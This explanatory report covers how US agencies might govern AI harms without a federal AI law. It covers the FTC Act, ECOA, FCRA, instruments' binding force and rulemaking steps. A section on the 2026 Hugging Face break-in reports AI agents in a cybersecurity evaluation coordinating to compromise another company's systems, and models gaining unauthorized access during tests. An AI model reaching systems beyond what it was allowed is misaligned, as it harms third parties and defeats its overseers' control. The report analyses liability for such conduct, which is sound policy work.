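# Whether US agency rules will govern AI harms in the absence of legislation

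## The argument that agencies will fill the gap left by Congress

The United States has no general law on artificial intelligence. Members of Congress have held hearings, published reports and introduced dozens of bills since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but by December 2026 they had enacted only narrow measures. None of these sets out in general terms what a company owes to the people its AI systems injure. These systems injure people when, for example, a bank's model wrongly turns down a loan applicant or a company's chatbot gives a customer a misleading answer. An injury caused by an automated system's output or action is called an algorithmic harm.

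Older laws on lending, selling and hiring still apply when software does the work. When no AI-specific statute covers an AI harm, the requirements companies follow are the default approach to that harm. One argument holds that federal agencies will set this default, led by financial and consumer regulators. These include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive practices in most of the economy; the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders and other sellers of financial products to households; and the regulators that examine banks.

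### The chain of claims

Spelled out, the argument runs through five claims:

1. Congress passes no broad AI law.
2. Many algorithmic harms already fall under older statutes, such as those against credit discrimination or deceptive selling.
3. Financial and consumer regulators act first, because they already have the power to write rules under those statutes and to punish violations.
4. Companies build their compliance programs around what the regulators say.
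5. When legislators finally write a law, they copy the arrangements that companies already follow.

Each claim depends on the ones before it, so the argument fails if any of them is false. For example, if companies ignore a regulator's opinion because it is not binding, it hardly matters how many old statutes cover the harm.

Sarah Myers West, a former AI adviser to the FTC and managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, has said that if Congress does not act, consumer protection agencies, financial regulators and similar bodies will have to try to regulate AI with existing laws. She warned that many agencies need more money for the extra work, and that court challenges increasingly threaten to limit their authority, which could leave the problem to state legislatures. West predicts only that agencies will try, and her warnings are reasons to doubt that they will impose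 requirements companies have to obey.

The best-known official version of this argument is a joint statement from April 2023. In it, the FTC, the CFPB, the Department of Justice and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, said their existing powers cover automated systems just as they cover other practices. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, added, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, later quoted. Ten agencies signed a second statement a year later.

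*Regulators take aim at rapidly developing AI technology to protect consumers* (Lewis, 2023) reports that the CFPB said it had fined banks whose mismanaged automated systems led to wrongful foreclosures, car repossessions and lost benefit payments. Rohit Chopra, then its director, argued that companies cannot really use an AI system whose decisions they do not understand, since the law requires lenders to explain adverse credit decisions. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center who welcomed the agencies' joint statement, summed up their message as "This is our opinion on this. We're watching." That is a fair account of the statement's legal weight, since it gave companies no new duties and any force it had came from the statutes behind it.

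In 2024 the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group, made this argument at length, with more than 80 recommendations for action under existing statutes. In 2020 the White House budget office had told agencies to do part of this work themselves by listing the statutes that let them regulate AI, but only the Department of Health and Human Services replied in detail. The recommendations covered the White House, the labor and education departments, the housing regulators and nine financial bodies. They left out the FTC, which in the two groups' view had already taken the lead.

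They started with agencies because Congress had largely failed to act on technology for thirty years and showed no sign of changing. They did not consider relying on agencies a good arrangement, and they wanted legislation too. They also did not assess how each recommendation would fare in court, a serious omission given what they expected the Supreme Court to do. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had long deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overturned that doctrine the same year.

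In *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024) gave several reasons why regulators would move before anyone else. Agencies can move faster than Congress, they employ technologists, and they can subpoena material that companies treat as trade secrets. A private plaintiff must show a concrete injury before a federal court will hear the case, while an agency can act on a small risk to many people. Sharma and Rozenshtein also listed what holds agencies back, chiefly tight budgets, competition from private-sector salaries, and political appointees who may reverse their predecessors. They counted an agency's freedom to repeal its own rules as an advantage because technology changes, but that freedom also gives companies a reason to delay spending on compliance.

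There is some evidence that companies, or at least their lawyers, listen to the FTC. Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump made chair of the agency in 2025, testified to a Senate committee in April 2026. A law firm's client note, *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026), turned the session into a checklist for compliance teams, advising them to test their AI marketing claims and their safeguards for minors. In October, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, by Zweifel-Keegan, who heads the Washington office of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, discussed Ferguson's remark at a public event that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan argued that this insistence on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies would need logs of who authorized an AI agent's task and with what permissions.

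A remark at an event has no legal force. A specialist reads this one as a standard, which supports the argument, but advice to companies is weaker evidence than a count of what companies did. The next chair could also drop the standard without any formal action.

### Existing law first: Ferguson's position

Ferguson agrees with Khan that existing law applies to AI but draws a different conclusion. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he said that this was not the time for new laws. As Zweifel-Keegan recounted, Ferguson would consider new powers only once product liability and consumer protection law had proved insufficient, and even then he would not let incumbent companies decide how the government should regulate them. Ten days earlier, he had said that, in his personal opinion, AI companies lobbying for both regulation and exemptions from antitrust law were asking for "barriers to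 entry" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

West and the Center for American Progress see existing statutes as the fallback if Congress fails to act. Ferguson thinks those statutes must be fully tested before Congress starts legislating, and the free-market writer John Chisholm recommends the same order in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*. Khan wants officials to use existing laws while Congress also acts. In the autumn of 2026 she published an op-ed urging officials to use those laws against the AI giants, which she discussed in *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026). Days later she called on Congress to help, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

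Ferguson also reads the old statutes more narrowly than Khan did, and two chairs can disagree about nearly every case that tests existing law even when both say it applies. As a commissioner, Ferguson (2024), in *Staying in Our Lane*, warned enforcement officials against the temptation to solve other problems with consumer protection law. In April 2026 he told senators that the FTC should not "become the general all-purpose AI regulator", according to Hughes (2026), in *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*. At the same hearing he promised to use existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-facilitated fraud, according to Koenig (2026), in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*. His tone hardened after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, and the FTC has since opened investigations of AI companies.

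### The record of Congress

The simplest rival prediction is that Congress will act, and it does pass narrow laws. In May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with nonconsensual sexual images, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms covered by the Act have had to remove such content within 48 hours of a victim's request. Even for this new law, Congress assigned enforcement of the removal duty to an existing agency, the FTC. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) describes the agency's preparations.

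Broader bills have stalled, and much of the dispute is about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were still looking for votes to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, joined four colleagues from both parties in releasing a more developed proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

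Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but leave in place state laws on their use or deployment. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the floor that states had built into a federal ceiling.

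A wrongful loan denial to a single applicant falls far below those thresholds. If Congress passed this draft, which most people would call a broad AI law, older statutes and whatever the states have added would still largely govern everyday harms in lending or customer service. The draft is also evidence against the idea that later law will copy the agencies. Trahan's office explained that it would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so on this point the drafters followed state legislatures. One draft proves little, but no comparable example supports the idea that later law will copy the agencies.

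In September 2026, a series of grim warnings from AI company leaders suddenly made AI legislation seem more urgent. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members had by then introduced dozens of AI bills. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until safeguards passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson told the AI companies to slow themselves down if they wanted to, while Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted Congress to act immediately. Most members then went home until after the November election. According to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), Congress stalled because Republicans could not agree among themselves and Democrats, who expected to win at least one chamber, seemed content to wait.

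Democrats won both chambers of Congress and take control in January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the result could bring a federal standard, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Any bill still has to get past a president who prefers light regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the threat of a veto as an opening for a modest law.

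The proposals pending after the election are narrower than the June draft, and several concern liability or children. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Hawley's GUARD Act would restrict AI companions for children. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

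### States or courts instead

Other observers expect the states to set the default rules. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the center-left tech industry group Chamber of Progress, complained to NPR of a "creep of blue state laws" that adds up to a muddled national standard. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told NPR that Texas, Florida and Utah had led the way in holding technology companies to account while Congress failed to act. The two disagree about which states matter and whether to welcome their influence, but both describe states, rather than federal agencies, as taking the lead. Federal preemption of state laws could prove this prediction wrong. The Trump administration and House Republican leaders favor preemption, while many Democrats and some Republicans oppose it.

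The Trump administration favors relying on lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety comes from making AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, agrees that existing liability law works better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The case for relying on lawsuits is fairly strong where an identifiable person suffers a large loss, but it looks weaker for AI agents that act on their own. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for software, and nobody has settled whether a model's developer or its business customer should be liable for the damage. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might commit what would be a crime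 if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Speakers on the panel that Keith covered in October, in *Panel* (2026), also doubted that existing laws reach every risk.

Weil's point also weakens the agency argument, since agencies depend on old statutes too. But the gap is smaller for agencies. Ferguson insists that an AI agent is a tool and that the company behind it is responsible for what it does, and the consumer protection law he enforces does not generally require proof of intent to deceive.

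These predictions can all come true, for different harms. Agencies might decide how a bank explains a refused loan, state legislatures might decide what the largest developers disclose, and juries might decide who pays when an AI agent breaks into someone's computer. A forecast about "AI regulation" as a whole is therefore not much use to someone concerned about a particular harm.

### What each legal instrument binds

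Agencies put out many kinds of document, and press coverage tends to call all of them rules. The differences decide who has to obey.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Everyone within its terms, and the agencies that enforce it | A new statute, or a ruling that it is unconstitutional |
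| Rule | An agency, normally after public notice and comment | Every company the rule covers, and the agency itself | A new rulemaking, a court ruling or an act of Congress |
| Guidance | An agency, by itself | No company | The agency withdraws it |
| Supervisory finding | Bank examiners | In practice, the bank they examined | Examiners close or drop it |
| Consent order | An agency and one company, by settlement | That company | It expires, or the agency sets it aside |

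A rule is the closest thing to a statute that an agency can make. As Sharma and Rozenshtein explain, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers them and only then issues a final version. Nobody has to comply before that last step. The Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive analytics but later withdrew it, so it never bound any firm.

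Guidance is an agency's published interpretation of an existing law, such as a circular, bulletin, or policy statement. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) restates the usual limit that such documents create no obligations for anyone outside the executive branch, and that officials may not use them to demand more than the statute or regulation does. Companies often follow guidance anyway because it indicates how the agency will probably interpret the law when it decides whom to pursue next. If a company refuses and the agency sues, the agency must prove that the company violated the statute or a rule, not just the guidance.

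Supervision applies only to banks and some other financial firms. Examiners visit, review how the bank tests and monitors its models, and write up what they want fixed. The findings go only to that bank and normally stay confidential, so its competitors may never learn of them. A bank that ignores the findings risks a formal enforcement action, even though they are not court orders, and bankers know that the examiners will be back.

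In a consent order, which is public, a company accepts a list of obligations, usually without admitting fault. Lawyers elsewhere study the text to predict what the agency will target next. The order doesn't bind other companies, though they risk enforcement if they do what it forbids. An agency can also undo a consent order, as the FTC did in 2025 with one against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool.

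Statutes also limit the remedies agencies can obtain for injured people. For forty years the FTC relied on Section 13(b) of its founding act for most of the money it returned to fraud victims. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorize such payments, even when a company has broken the law. The FTC has asked Congress to restore the power.

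### Questions to ask of an agency action

When an agency announces that it has acted on AI, these questions separate a binding requirement from a statement of intent:

- Which statute does the agency rely on, and do its terms reach this harm and this company?
- What kind of instrument is it? If it is a rule, is it final, and from what date must companies comply?
- Who has to obey: a whole industry, one bank, one company that settled, or nobody?
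- What happens to a company that does not comply, and does an injured person get anything?
- Has a court upheld the agency's reading of the statute, or has nobody challenged it yet?
- Could the next agency head cancel it with a signature, or would that take a new rulemaking?
- Does the agency have the people to enforce it? In April 2026 two of the FTC's five seats had occupants, after Trump fired two Democratic commissioners and a Republican left for another post, as Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* notes.
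- Does state law already demand more of the company, and does the federal action displace that law or leave it standing?

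## Checking whether an existing statute covers the harm

Older statutes can apply to AI without mentioning it, but each sets a test with several parts, called elements. An agency that cannot prove every element loses the case, however bad the harm.

### Deception and unfairness

The widest of these statutes is the Federal Trade Commission Act, whose Section 5 bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in most kinds of business. The FTC can win on either ground. Under a policy statement it adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive when all of these hold:

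- The company makes a claim, leaves something out or acts in a way that is likely to mislead.
- A consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances would probably be misled.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

To prove deception, the FTC does not have to show intent or that anyone lost money, so the deception standard suits much of what AI companies tell their customers. In January 2024, for example, the FTC reminded companies that sell access to AI models to keep their privacy promises, wherever they had made them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Need A Reminder About AI Privacy Compliance?* (2024). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted thirteen FTC cases between 2024 and May 2026 over "AI washing", meaning false or inflated claims about an AI product. Seven of the last eight concerned claims to business customers, so a company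 can also be a "consumer" when it buys something.

Unfairness is harder to prove. Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1994, and it has three parts:

- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- The benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and a small loss to each of many people can qualify. People can reasonably avoid an injury if they have reason to expect it and a way to escape it, so they can rarely avoid harm from a flaw in a model they do not know is scoring them. The FTC must also weigh the harm against what the practice gives consumers, such as lower prices, and against the cost of preventing the harm. Congress also barred the agency from basing an unfairness finding mainly on public policy,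 so the FTC cannot condemn a practice simply because it thinks the practice is bad for society.

The FTC cannot enforce Section 5 against banks. The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 fills most of that gap. It bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices by banks, lenders and other sellers of consumer financial products, and its tests for unfairness and deception are nearly the same as Section 5's. The CFPB enforces it against large banks and many other financial companies, and bank regulators enforce it against smaller banks.

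### Lending, credit reports and investment advice

Other statutes are narrower and more specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating in any part of a credit transaction because of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people whose income comes from public assistance and people who have exercised their rights under consumer credit law.

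A model can discriminate by race without a field for race in its data. Nicol Turner Lee told a House subcommittee that an applicant's name or location can signal race (*Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, 2025). Lenders can also predict financial behavior from people's email provider, type of device or whether they capitalize their names. If a lender picks such data to keep a group out, that is ordinary discrimination. If it picks the data because they predict repayment, and a group loses out anyway, the case depends on disparate impact, and the CFPB's position on that has changed with the administration.

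ECOA also requires lenders to tell applicants their decision, generally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If a lender turns an applicant down, the applicant has a right to the specific reasons, even when an algorithm made the decision.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers companies that compile information about people and sell reports on them to lenders, employers, landlords or insurers. These companies must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". If someone disputes an entry, the company must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete whatever it cannot verify. A business that rejects someone because of a report must tell them so and name the company that supplied the report.

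In 2021 the FTC warned that the Fair Credit Reporting Act can apply when companies use an algorithm to deny people work, housing, credit or insurance, according to Slashdot's *FTC Issues Stern Warning*. The act has two limits that matter for AI. An error in a report does not break the accuracy rule if the procedures behind the report were reasonable. And a lender that builds a model from its own customer records is generally not selling reports, so the accuracy and dispute duties may apply to its data suppliers but not to the model.

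Securities law bans fraud in connection with buying or selling securities. To prove a violation of the main antifraud provision, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must show intent or recklessness. Investment advisers are also fiduciaries, so they owe their clients duties of care and loyalty and must disclose conflicts of interest. The SEC can prove some violations of those duties by showing negligence. Brokers have a narrower duty under an SEC rule, Regulation Best Interest, to recommend only what is in an ordinary customer's best interest.

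In *Financial Regulatory Agencies*, the finance chapter of the Center for American Progress report, Phillips and Conner applied these duties to software. In their view, brokers may be liable for trades that an AI system botches or fails to make, and both advisers and brokers may be liable if one gives conflicted advice. Because the duty belongs to the firm, an agency suing for negligence does not have to establish what the software "intended".

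Phillips and Conner also listed laws that protect the financial system but give an injured person nothing. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, for instance, a bank breaks the law if its opaque model misses transactions it should have reported as possible money laundering. An injured person can sue under many provisions of ECOA and the FCRA without waiting for an agency, but only the government can sue under Section 5 or the Consumer Financial Protection Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

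### Eight harms and the law that may cover them

The table applies these statutes to some common and newer harms. "Arguable" marks a theory that the FTC has used in a settlement without a court ruling on it. "No clear statute" means an agency would have to stretch an existing law, but the company could still be at risk.

| Harm | Statute | Agency | Remedy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lender's chatbot misstates a fee | Consumer Financial Protection Act; Section 5 if the lender is not a bank | CFPB, FTC or bank regulators | Refunds and penalties | Clear |
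| A credit model rejects applicants because of race or sex | ECOA; also the Fair Housing Act for home loans | CFPB, FTC, bank regulators, Justice Department | Damages and court orders; applicants can sue | Clear if deliberate |
| A screening company reports a stranger's eviction as the applicant's | FCRA | CFPB, FTC | Correction and damages; the applicant can sue | Clear if its procedures were poor |
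| An automated adviser steers clients to funds that pay it more, without telling them | Investment Advisers Act | SEC | Penalties and surrender of profits | Clear |
| A seller exaggerates what its AI product can do | Section 5, deception | FTC | Order to stop; money mostly by settlement | Clear |
| A store's facial recognition wrongly flags shoppers as thieves | Section 5, unfairness | FTC | Order limiting its use | Arguable |
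| An algorithm charges some shoppers more for the same goods | No general federal ban; Section 5 if the seller misleads them | FTC | Depends on the theory | No clear statute |
| An AI agent breaks into a third party's computers | Federal hacking law or Section 5, both uncertain | Justice Department, FTC | Prosecution or an order, if the proof holds | No clear statute |

Even when a statute clearly covers a harm, the victims may not be compensated. Since the Supreme Court ended the FTC's usual way of getting refunds, the agency often has to negotiate for money or find another statute. In the most recent of DLA Piper's thirteen cases, three companies had marketed a supposed AI "Active Listening" tool. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, CMG Media agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each, with 20 years of monitoring for all three. The FTC has also tried using a law against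 obtaining people's financial information by deceit. Another firm, Kelley Drye, considers that law a less stable substitute in ordinary deception cases, where it may have little to do with the wrong committed.

### A chatbot that misstates a fee

Suppose a lender's chatbot tells borrowers that a late payment costs $10, while the contract says $35. The chatbot's answer is the lender's claim because the lender chose to answer customers this way. A reasonable borrower would believe a specific figure from the lender's own service, and small print saying that the chatbot can make mistakes would probably not correct that false impression. Price is plainly material. The answer is therefore deceptive, whether or not anyone at the lender knew about the error.

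An agency could also allege unfairness. If 20,000 borrowers each paid $25 more than they expected, the injury would total $500,000. A borrower who relied on the answer could not easily have avoided the fee, though the lender would point out that the contract gave the right figure. The lender would struggle to show that the wrong figure had any benefit. Deception is the simpler claim because the agency doesn't have to measure the loss or argue about whether borrowers should have read the contract.

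The CFPB's action against Hello Digit is a close precedent. Phillips and Conner note that the agency fined the company $2.7 million because its app, which automatically moved customers' money into savings, caused users to incur overdraft fees. An algorithm caused the harm, and the CFPB did not need a new law to address it.

The main uncertainty is whether anyone will bring the case. One wrong answer to one borrower would meet the legal test, but no agency is likely to spend time on it. If none acts, the borrower has to rely on contract law, state consumer law or any other lending statute that applies.

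### An agent that breaks into someone else's system

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a much harder case. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*).

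The obvious statute to check is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. At the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained the difficulty of applying it. If "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident, he said, the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

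The law does not allow this substitution. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must prove the defendant meant to gain access and knew the facts that made it unauthorized, and that no human at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors also cannot easily attribute the intent to the company as a whole. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* points out that a corporation's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees.

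Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, thinks that only the first company to suffer such an incident can plead ignorance. He argued that after a second, third or fourth incident, developers know what their products can do. Bailey's view fits the statute's present wording better, because knowing that an agent might break into some computer is different from intending it to enter a particular one. Kajunju's point would carry more weight under a law against recklessness.

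The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, came close to the question in August 2026, when it ruled that under the hacking law a person, not an AI tool, does the "accessing." The technology blog Techdirt observed that it is difficult to work out which person. The ruling makes it harder to blame the software, but it does not establish the missing intent.

Section 5 avoids that problem because unfairness requires no intent. People outside OpenAI could hardly have avoided an attack they knew nothing about. OpenAI could say that testing a model's hacking skills makes the public safer, but the FTC could answer that a better-sealed test would have kept that benefit. The FTC's case is weakest on the first part of the unfairness test, substantial injury to consumers, because Hugging Face is a company and was not buying anything in this episode. The case would be better if the FTC could show that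 the agents had exposed the data of Hugging Face's users or had cost them money.

A deception claim might work for later incidents. At the end of September 2026, the leading developers signed safety commitments at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding". Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to be able to enforce such promises. A company that falsely told the public it ran certain controls could be liable, though the FTC would still have to show that the statement mattered to consumers. The commitments do not help with the July break-in because they were made after it.

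Ohm was more hopeful about civil law than criminal law. He told the senators that Section 5 and state tort law, which covers negligence and defective products, could both provide a basis for holding companies accountable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he told Liu that relying on existing law would mean "a lot of confusing case law", and he preferred a clearer statute. He urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took reasonable care, for cases where agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. He also suggested amending the hacking law so that consumers could sue developers and deployers over an agent's attack, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. That law already lets some victims sue, but they first have to prove a violation,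 including intent.

The FTC and a nonprofit are already testing existing laws. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and is reportedly looking at controls on agents, handling of consumer data and incidents outside test environments. The nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. It is seeking an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

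### Using unfairness against discrimination

The Hugging Face case is hard to bring under Section 5 because the victim was a business. Biased AI is hard to bring under it for a different reason, which is that Congress has passed separate laws against discrimination, each specifying who must obey it and whom it protects. Nobody has settled whether the FTC may use its unfairness authority against discrimination those laws don't cover.

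Selbst and Barocas (2022), in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, made the fullest case that the FTC may use its existing authority against algorithmic discrimination. They argued that this authority covers a wider range of commerce, companies, harms and business practices than discrimination law does. For example, a company that sells hiring software is usually not the employer, so employment law may not reach it even if its product causes the discrimination. The FTC can act against the seller. The Regulatory Review's *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) reports that, in their view, the agency needs no new legislation to do so. Selbst and Barocas based their approach on the FTC's data security work, in which the agency built up its expectations case by case.

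The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used a facial recognition system that falsely tagged customers as shoplifters, particularly women and people of color, and that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to check the system's accuracy, as FTC (2025) staff recounted. The federal law against discrimination in public places covers hotels, restaurants and theaters, but generally not shops, and it does not prohibit sex discrimination. The FTC could still allege that Rite Aid's conduct was unfair. Rite Aid settled, so no court decided whether that theory was sound.

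Opponents say that this lets an agency invent duties that Congress never set. They argue that if Congress left shops out of a discrimination law, the FTC should not use a general word like "unfair" to bring them in. Selbst and Barocas anticipated the objection that unfairness does not include discrimination. They also answered a challenge under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. Ferguson similarly argued in his dissent from the Rytr order that the FTC had stretched unfairness by punishing a toolmaker for what its customers might do.

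The objection is weaker for some harms than for others. Shoppers whom staff follow or throw out because of a false match are injured whatever their race, so the FTC can prove unfairness in the ordinary way and use the racial pattern as evidence that the company didn't test its system. The FTC's case is much more vulnerable to the objection when the unequal treatment is itself the injury, because the agency is then deciding what counts as discrimination. An example is an advertising system that shows one group fewer offers when nobody can say what any person lost.

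Even some who want the FTC to act would prefer a formal rule. Upturn's *Comments on the FTC's proposed rulemaking on commercial surveillance and data security* argued that civil rights laws had not kept pace with technology and that the FTC must use rulemaking to fill the gaps. A rule would tell companies in advance what to do, but it would not settle whether the FTC has the power to act.

### Proposals to give agencies more power

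Several people who favor agency action think the agencies need more power than they have. In *A Comprehensive and Distributed Approach to AI Regulation* (2023), Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed giving agencies new powers to subpoena information about algorithmic systems that make decisions about people, and to write rules for the most consequential of these systems within their own fields. Engler wanted existing agencies to regulate AI, but he did not think their existing statutes would let them do it well.

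Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced a similar bill, H.R. 9125, the *Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026*, on 3 June 2026. It would let any agency that enforces a federal law write rules on the use of an algorithmic decision-making system. The agency would first have to determine, from available evidence, that the use is likely to "materially contribute" to violations of that law. Breaking the rule would count as breaking the law in civil and administrative cases. The bill defines these systems broadly enough to include software that uses ordinary statistics, if it makes a decision or can change the outcome of one.

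The bill would also require an agency that found a use likely to contribute to violations, but wrote no rule, to explain its reasons to Congress in a public report every two years. States could still regulate such systems except where their rules conflicted with the federal ones. Unlike Engler's plan, the bill contains no new subpoena power.

According to the bill's findings, existing laws "may already prohibit" some harmful uses, but uncertainty about their scope may hinder clear regulation. This is weaker than an admission that agencies lack authority, and a sponsor can reasonably want to remove a doubt that she thinks is unfounded. But a bill to confirm that authority would be unnecessary if everyone accepted it. MLex (2026) quoted the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend making a similar point about state investigations of AI agents in August. He said that flexible older laws were a sensible place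 to start, but that it would be a mistake to conclude that specific AI laws are unnecessary.

The disagreement is now partly partisan. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats want new security requirements after the agent break-ins, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws.

H.R. 9125 would help much more with harms that are already illegal, because every rule must aim to reduce violations of an existing law. If lenders' models were producing ECOA violations, regulators could require tests before a lender used a model, instead of waiting for rejected applicants to complain. The bill would do far less about a break-in by an AI agent, because if nobody intended the break-in, it may not violate the hacking law.

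## Writing a binding rule

H.R. 9125 would widen the agencies' power to write rules about algorithms, but most agencies already have some. Writing a rule takes a long time. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the basic steps, and later statutes and presidential orders have added more. An agency can stop at any point before its final vote.

### From statute to effective date

A typical rule goes through these steps:

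1. The agency identifies a statute that authorizes the rule. A court can strike the rule down later if the statute doesn't stretch that far, so the agency's lawyers start here.
2. It publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with the text of the rule and the reasons for it.
3. It estimates the costs and benefits and publishes the estimates with the proposal, so that people can attack the numbers too. It usually has to look separately at small businesses. Since February 2025, a presidential order has also required independent agencies such as the SEC and the FTC to send important rules to the White House for review.
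4. Anyone may comment, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency must answer the significant objections. It may change the text in response, but if the final version departs so far from the proposal that nobody could have seen it coming, a court may send it back.
5. The agency's commissioners vote on the final rule. At an agency with a single head, such as the CFPB, the director signs it.
6. The rule takes effect, normally at least 30 days after publication and often much later, to give companies time to prepare.

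### The FTC's longer route

The FTC must take extra steps to write a rule against unfair or deceptive practices. Congress created a separate procedure for these rules in 1975 and made it harder in 1980. Before proposing a rule, the FTC must publish an advance notice that describes the problem and the options it is considering, take comments, and send the notice to its congressional oversight committees. It must also have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, based on either orders it has already issued against the practice or other evidence of a widespread pattern.

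After the FTC proposes a rule, people with an interest in it can ask for an informal hearing. If they dispute a material fact, they may be allowed to cross-examine witnesses. The final rule must define the forbidden practices specifically, and the FTC must explain how common they are, why they are unfair or deceptive, and how the rule will affect the economy.

The prevalence requirement is harder to meet for new AI practices because there are few orders against them and little data about them. The FTC can most easily write rules about conduct it has been punishing for years. Congress sometimes exempts the agency from this procedure by ordering a particular rule and letting it use the ordinary rulemaking steps, as it did for children's online privacy.

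### The rule on fake reviews

The FTC's rule on fake reviews and testimonials, which completed the longer procedure, applies to AI-generated text. The agency published its advance notice in the autumn of 2022, proposed the rule in mid-2023, held a hearing in February 2024 and issued the final version that August. All five commissioners, including Ferguson, voted for it. The rule took effect on 21 October 2024, about two years after the process began.

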